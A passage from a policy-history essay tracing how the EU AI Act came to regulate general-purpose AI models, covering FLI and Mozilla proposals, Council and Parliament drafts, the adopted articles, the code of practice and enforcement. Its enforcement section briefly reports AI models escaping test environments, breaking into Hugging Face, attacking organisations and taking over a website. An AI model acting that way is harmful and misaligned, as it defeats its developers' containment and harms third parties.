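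The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, examined the division of duties in more detail in a November brief, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. In its example, which is similar to the CV-screening firm, company A asks job applicants for writing samples and summarises them with a language model rented from company B. To improve the summaries, A trains the model further on samples from past applicants. A cannot document B's original training data or the model's architecture. B does not know what A is doing with the model, cannot see A's additional data and cannot design oversight for A's recruiters. Neither can comply alone, so Mozilla wanted B to meet the requirements as far as it could, undergo a conformity assessment and give A the missing information. A would test the system in realistic conditions and supervise its use.

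Mozilla also criticized the opt-out because it let developers shield themselves simply by excluding high-risk uses in their instructions. This criticism overlooks the good-faith condition, but Mozilla was right that developers would have gained more by forbidding risky uses than by making their models safer for those uses.

Mozilla partly sided with industry on open source. Its brief proposed exempting open-source models that were not commercial services, provided their developers published the information other companies needed to comply. The civil society letter had called for the same duties however a developer released its system. Mozilla's condition would have given the CV-screening firm the information it lacked, but not the staff to correct a flaw in the model, which was the other concern raised in the letter.

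### What the Council put off

The Council's draft had already moved closer to the industry associations' position when they published their statement. Open Future's *New Czech presidency compromise proposal* (2022) dates the change to 23 September. The Czech draft kept general-purpose AI within the Act, but the selected requirements would no longer apply directly. The Commission would first have to specify how they applied through *implementing acts*, which are detailed rules it writes under powers granted by a law.

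The member states adopted their common position, called a general approach, on 6 December. Open Future's *The council adopts common position on the AI Act* reported that the provisions on general-purpose AI had not changed since late September. According to the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), the Commission would have to consult and carry out a detailed impact assessment before writing the rules. It would also have to consider the value chain, technical feasibility, and developments in the market and technology.

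The Council had therefore accepted that some high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems, but had not decided what a developer would have to do to meet them. Schyns expected the delay to last at least a year and a half. Until it ended, the CV-screening firm could not cite a settled set of requirements that its supplier had to meet.

There was a reasonable case for waiting, because nobody had yet shown how to test a language model against every possible high-risk use, and the Commission could update an implementing act faster than Parliament and the Council could amend a law. In its brief, Mozilla accepted the use of an implementing act if the AI Act gave the Commission a clear mandate to divide responsibilities. Otherwise, Mozilla warned, the companies with the most money for lobbying could weaken the duties out of public view.

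### How much of this was FLI's doing

The timing is consistent with FLI having influenced the French text. The articles in the May paper came from recommendations FLI had published in March, and on 21 March FLI's president, Max Tegmark, spoke at a parliamentary hearing on the Act. According to FLI, he asked for general-purpose systems to meet Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Less than two months later, the French text required this of systems with possible high-risk uses.

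But FLI's own paper weakens the case, because it reported that several member states had commented on Slovenia's article and that France was already considering moving it to Article 4a. The shared article number may therefore have come from the Council, and the shared wording in the definition came from Slovenia. In its progress report of 16 May, published by the Council of the European Union, the French presidency said the drafts drew on written comments from the governments. It credited no outside group for the part on general-purpose AI. A government could have passed on FLI's ideas in such comments, but ALLAI and Axel Voss had been pressing similar points.

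The contents of the two texts are better evidence of influence than their dates. They have in common mainly duties on the developer and help for companies further down the chain, which several others also wanted. The more distinctive parts of FLI's plan were outside assessment and duties on every general-purpose system regardless of its terms of use, and France adopted neither. FLI probably helped make the case for regulating developers, but there is little sign that the French drafters worked from its articles.

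FLI's ideas may have influenced an amendment in Parliament. Schyns quotes a proposal from the liberal group Renew under which the original developers would have to comply only with the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This is the one requirement FLI had singled out, but FLI meant it as a minimum, not as the full extent of the developers' obligations.

Politico reported in November 2022 that FLI had become a force in the debate on the Act and that Google and Microsoft were losing, but FLI's reputation in November is weak evidence about a text from May. In January 2023, Schyns compiled a list of the ten lobbyists with the most recorded meetings on AI with members of Parliament. Google led with 28, and FLI was not on the list. The count has large gaps because most members don't have to report their meetings, and it does not cover the Council.

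Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), the group's summary of the Schyns report, came to the opposite conclusion from Politico. It said the companies' lobbying had "generated the desired results", because both the Council and Parliament had postponed the question. The two conclusions mostly rest on different comparisons. Microsoft had wanted no special section on general-purpose AI, and the Council adopted one. The Council's text was less favourable to the big developers than Article 52a, but it gave them at least 18 months more than the French text of May.

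It is harder to establish whether lobbying won them that time. Google's July paper came before the Czech draft and may have contributed to it. The joint industry statement came four days after that draft, so it cannot have caused the change, and its demand for complete exclusion failed. Schyns concedes that the Council's secrecy makes it difficult to trace how the lobbying worked. The May minutes suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the governments disagreed about whether to regulate general-purpose AI at all, and handing the details to the Commission let them adopt a common position anyway.

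## From ChatGPT to the adopted rules

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council adopted its common position on general-purpose AI *systems*. Parliament voted on its position on 14 June 2023 and placed its main duties on the models underlying such systems.

### Article 28b

ChatGPT is a system: a chat window, filters and other ordinary software around one of OpenAI's GPT models. Other companies can build the same model into their own products. Parliament called such a model a *foundation model*, and under its new Article 28b the provider would have to:

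- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks, including risks to fundamental rights and democracy
- check the training data for suitability and bias
- test the model's performance, safety and cybersecurity
- give companies further down the chain documentation and instructions
- run a quality management system
- register the model in the EU database

Providers of generative models would also have to guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

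FLI's articles and the French draft had both borrowed the high-risk requirements, which assume a particular use. Parliament's Article 28b was a separate list of requirements, most of which a developer could meet without knowing what its customers planned to do. It had a lot in common with FLI's Article 4a but covered more risks, because FLI had asked developers to assess only misuse. But Parliament did not require a notified body, and mentioned independent experts only as one possible method.

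### What FLI asked for in July 2023

Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, supported Article 28b but wanted it to cover every general-purpose AI system. They feared that if foundation models had heavier duties, developers would avoid that label by keeping their systems out of other companies' products. They classed Anthropic's Claude as outside the label because Anthropic sold it directly. This worry looks misplaced, since Article 28b applied whether a provider offered a model on its own or inside a product. Their criticism of the words "broad data at scale" in Parliament's definition was stronger, because that wording could miss a model trained mostly in simulated environments.

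FLI again asked for a notified body to review each developer's documents and quality management. In its supporting argument, FLI went further than the clause, as it had in 2022, and called for auditors to test the systems themselves for dangerous capabilities and possible use as weapons.

The new idea was a "know your customer" check, borrowed from banking. Developers would ask customers how they planned to use a system, check later whether they were using it that way, and restrict or withdraw access if the developers found a risk. Intended use was the one fact developers lacked under every earlier draft, and these checks would have provided it. Brakel and Uuk expected the checks to apply to only a select number of customers, but their clause covered all "downstream deployers", which would include any employer that used a chatbot at work. The clause would also have let a large developer cut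 off a small customer on its own judgement.

Like Mozilla, they also objected to the French opt-out, and they wanted it removed.

### The resistance and the December deal

By autumn 2023 the negotiators were discussing a compromise with light duties for all models and heavier ones for the most powerful. In November France, Germany and Italy opposed it. In a joint paper they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no sanctions at first, and argued that the Act should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. France and Germany each had a company to protect (Mistral and Aleph Alpha, respectively) that was trying to catch up with the American developers.

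Their argument resembled the one Microsoft had made to the Czech presidency, and it has the same weakness, because some duties do not depend on how an AI system is used.

The negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December that kept the tiers. The three governments also got a code, but as a way for companies to show that they meet binding duties. Companies that breach those duties can be fined.

### The adopted rules

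Article 3(63) of the adopted Artificial Intelligence Act defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be integrated into a variety of other systems. The definition applies regardless of how the provider sells the model, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

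This still leaves "distinct tasks" undefined, the problem Uuk and colleagues had tried to solve. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites a recital under which a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and was trained in a certain way on large amounts of data. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines setting a rough lower limit of 10^23 training operations for models that generate language, images or video. Under them, a model that only transcribes speech or plays games is not general-purpose, whatever its size, which excludes AlphaStar, a system FLI had listed in 2022.

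Every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties under Article 53, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

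Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model poses *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to be this capable if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. The provider can contest this, and the Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

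Article 55 also requires providers in this upper tier to test their models, including with adversarial tests, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must report serious incidents and protect their models against theft and attack. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under Article 25, which covers the supply chain, a company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one becomes the provider of the high-risk system. The original provider must help that company unless it has clearly ruled out such a change, in which case it does not have to hand over its documentation. This exception is a remnant of the French opt-out. It is narrow because a disclaimer does not remove a model provider's duties under Article 53.

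### The code of practice

Article 56 called for a code of practice to turn these short provisions into concrete steps. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, two months late. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

Both sides objected to the drafts of the code. Members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act complained in March 2025 that the third draft made it optional to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The final code partly reversed this. Signatories must consider such risks, but only four risks are always on the list to be assessed: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The heads of more than forty European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act. Meta refused to sign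 the code, saying it went beyond the law. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The critics were right that the list is narrower than the Act, which also covers fundamental rights. The list suits FLI's long-standing concerns better than it suits anti-Muslim bias, the problem FLI raised first when it made its case in 2021.

The code also brought back some outside assessment. Signatories must have independent evaluators test their systemic-risk models, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed or the signatory cannot find a qualified evaluator.

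### What became of FLI's proposals

| FLI's proposal | Outcome | In the adopted rules |
|---|---|---|
| *From the 2022 paper* | | |
| Definition based on what a system can do | Another form | Same approach, applied to models and with a higher bar |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for all | Another form | Cybersecurity, for systemic-risk models only |
| Other core requirements as far as possible | Another form | Documentation for all; no general duty on data quality |
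| Assessment of foreseeable misuse | Another form | Assessment of systemic risks, upper tier only |
| Safety information for the supply chain | Adopted in large part | Article 53, for companies that build on the model |
| Regular checks for new risks | Another form | Continuing risk mitigation and incident reports, upper tier only |
| Registration in the EU database | Another form | Notice to the Commission, which publishes a list of upper-tier models |
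| Assessment by a notified body before sale | Dropped | Outside evaluation under the code; Commission evaluations |
| Declaration of conformity and CE mark | Dropped | Required for high-risk systems, not for models |
| Developer and adapting company both providers | Another form | One provides the model, the other the system |
| *Added in July 2023* | | |
| One class of general-purpose AI | Another form | One definition of a model, two tiers of duties |
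| "Know your customer" checks | Dropped | None |
| Built-in logging for general-purpose systems | Dropped | Required for high-risk systems only |
| No opt-out through terms of use | Adopted in large part | Article 53 applies regardless; a remnant in Article 25 |
| Independent AI Office | Another form | An office inside the Commission |
| Notice of planned releases | Another form | Notice when a model will meet the upper-tier threshold |

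The adopted rules follow FLI's proposals most closely on information and least closely on certification. Most of the other duties it proposed now apply only to the largest models, whereas in 2022 FLI wanted the same duties for GPT-3 and for an image recogniser that performs two tasks.

The loss of the notified body matters less than the table suggests. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand the model's weights and source code, as much access as the developer's own employees have, and that the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. FLI's notified body would have read documents, but it would have done so for every system before release, while the Commission chooses its cases and may act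 only after harm has occurred.

### Enforcement so far

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). For the first year the AI Office could only talk to companies, and its powers to investigate and fine them date from 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

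They came just after two serious incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) called the requests the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act.

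Incident reporting has been uneven. The Commission confirmed in September that it had received a report after OpenAI's agents took over a German website, according to AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). But Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, which FLI publishes, noted that OpenAI had filed no report on a separate incident involving RubyGems. Uuk also reported that the AI Office proposed requirements in November for the independent evaluators of systemic-risk models.

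No fine has followed yet. According to a Bloomberg report summarized in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission is preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December 2026 or January 2027. Officially, it has only requested information and is assessing the replies.

The Act is hard to apply to these incidents because they happened during internal testing, and it exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission could respond that Article 55 covers systemic risks arising from a model's development, but that is easier to argue for a model already on the market than for one that has never been released. FLI's 2022 articles would have had the same problem, since they also depended on a system being placed on the market.

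The EU also amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes its changes as "targeted amendments", which is fair for general-purpose models. The European Commission's online edition of the Act labels the passages that the Omnibus changed, and Article 53 has no such labels. The Omnibus did not move the start of enforcement either. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Commission's proposal would have made the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems based on general-purpose models. That would have changed who inspects a finished product, but not a model developer's obligations to its customers.

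The larger change was for high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported that their obligations, including those for AI used in employment, would start later. The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026) gives the new start date as 2 December 2027.

### The CV-screening firm under the adopted Act

The ten-person firm therefore has until December 2027 to comply. As before, it is the provider of a high-risk system, has to meet all seven core requirements and assesses its own compliance. Shrishak and Uuk proposed in their article that such companies be treated only as users, but the proposal failed.

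The firm does get help from the American developer, which must tell it what the model can and cannot do, where the training data came from and how they were filtered. The two must also agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs. If the developer withholds anything it must provide, the firm can complain to the AI Office, which is more than FLI's articles offered. The data requirement is also softer. The 2021 proposal required the firm's data to be free of errors and complete, while the adopted rules require this only "to the best extent possible".

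But the firm may not learn some of what it most needs to know, such as how the developer checked its training data for bias. The developer must document those methods for the authorities, but the minimum list of information for customers doesn't include them. The firm can argue that it needs them to comply, and the developer can reply that they are trade secrets. No one has to confirm before the model's release that it treats applicants with Muslim names fairly, so the firm must test that itself.

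Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Commission's original proposal, doubts that this will work well. In Spence's *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, he warns that smaller HR technology firms may struggle with the requirements while technical standards are missing.

An employer who pastes job applications straight into a general-purpose chatbot can still count as the provider of a system it did not build. Article 25 gives that role to anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, much as the Slovenian draft would have done in 2021.

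### Wording and influence

One phrase from FLI's circle does seem to have reached a legislative text. In 2022 Gutierrez and his co-authors defined general-purpose systems partly by tasks for which developers had "not intentionally and specifically trained" them. Parliament's June 2023 definition of a general-purpose AI system used "not intentionally and specifically designed". The pairing of adverbs is unusual, so someone in Parliament had probably read the 2022 definition or another document that repeated it.

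The similar wording shows little about the rules themselves, however. Parliament put its main duties on foundation models, which it defined in terms resembling a 2021 definition by Stanford University researchers. The adopted Act dropped the adverbs and refers to "a wide range of distinct tasks", which is close to the Gutierrez wording but also to Parliament's "distinctive tasks" and Stanford's "downstream tasks". Several people describing the same technology could easily have arrived at this phrase independently. The final definition also no longer depends on "broad data", as FLI had asked, but others may have asked for the same change.

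In its staff biography of Risto Uuk, FLI says only that Uuk "contributed to shaping" the provisions on general-purpose AI and systemic risk. That could mean anything from supplying a clause to attending meetings, and the biography gives no example. The July 2023 paper called for attention to systemic risks to society, but it proposed neither a computing threshold nor an upper tier. The EU had already used the idea of systemic risk in its law on online platforms.

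Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* retells an interview in which Mazzini said that ChatGPT's arrival created "enormous time pressure" and encouraged "apocalyptic scenarios". In this account, lawmakers facing the end of their terms in 2024 attached a section on general-purpose models to a nearly finished law instead of carefully writing a separate one. Mazzini criticizes the result and has reason to blame what happened after the proposal left the Commission.

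ChatGPT's release explains the hurry well, and probably the separate chapter on models. It cannot explain why the EU decided to regulate developers in the first place, because France had proposed duties for them six months earlier. FLI, ALLAI and others had been arguing for regulating developers since 2021.

FLI also helped to create the alarm that Mazzini describes. In March 2023 it published an open letter, signed by Elon Musk among others, calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In a public reply the following month, twelve members of Parliament working on AI legislation distanced themselves from the letter's more alarmist statements but agreed that very powerful AI needed its own rules. Their reply is more direct evidence of FLI's effect on legislators than anything in the definitions, but the letter contained none of the 2022 paper's articles.
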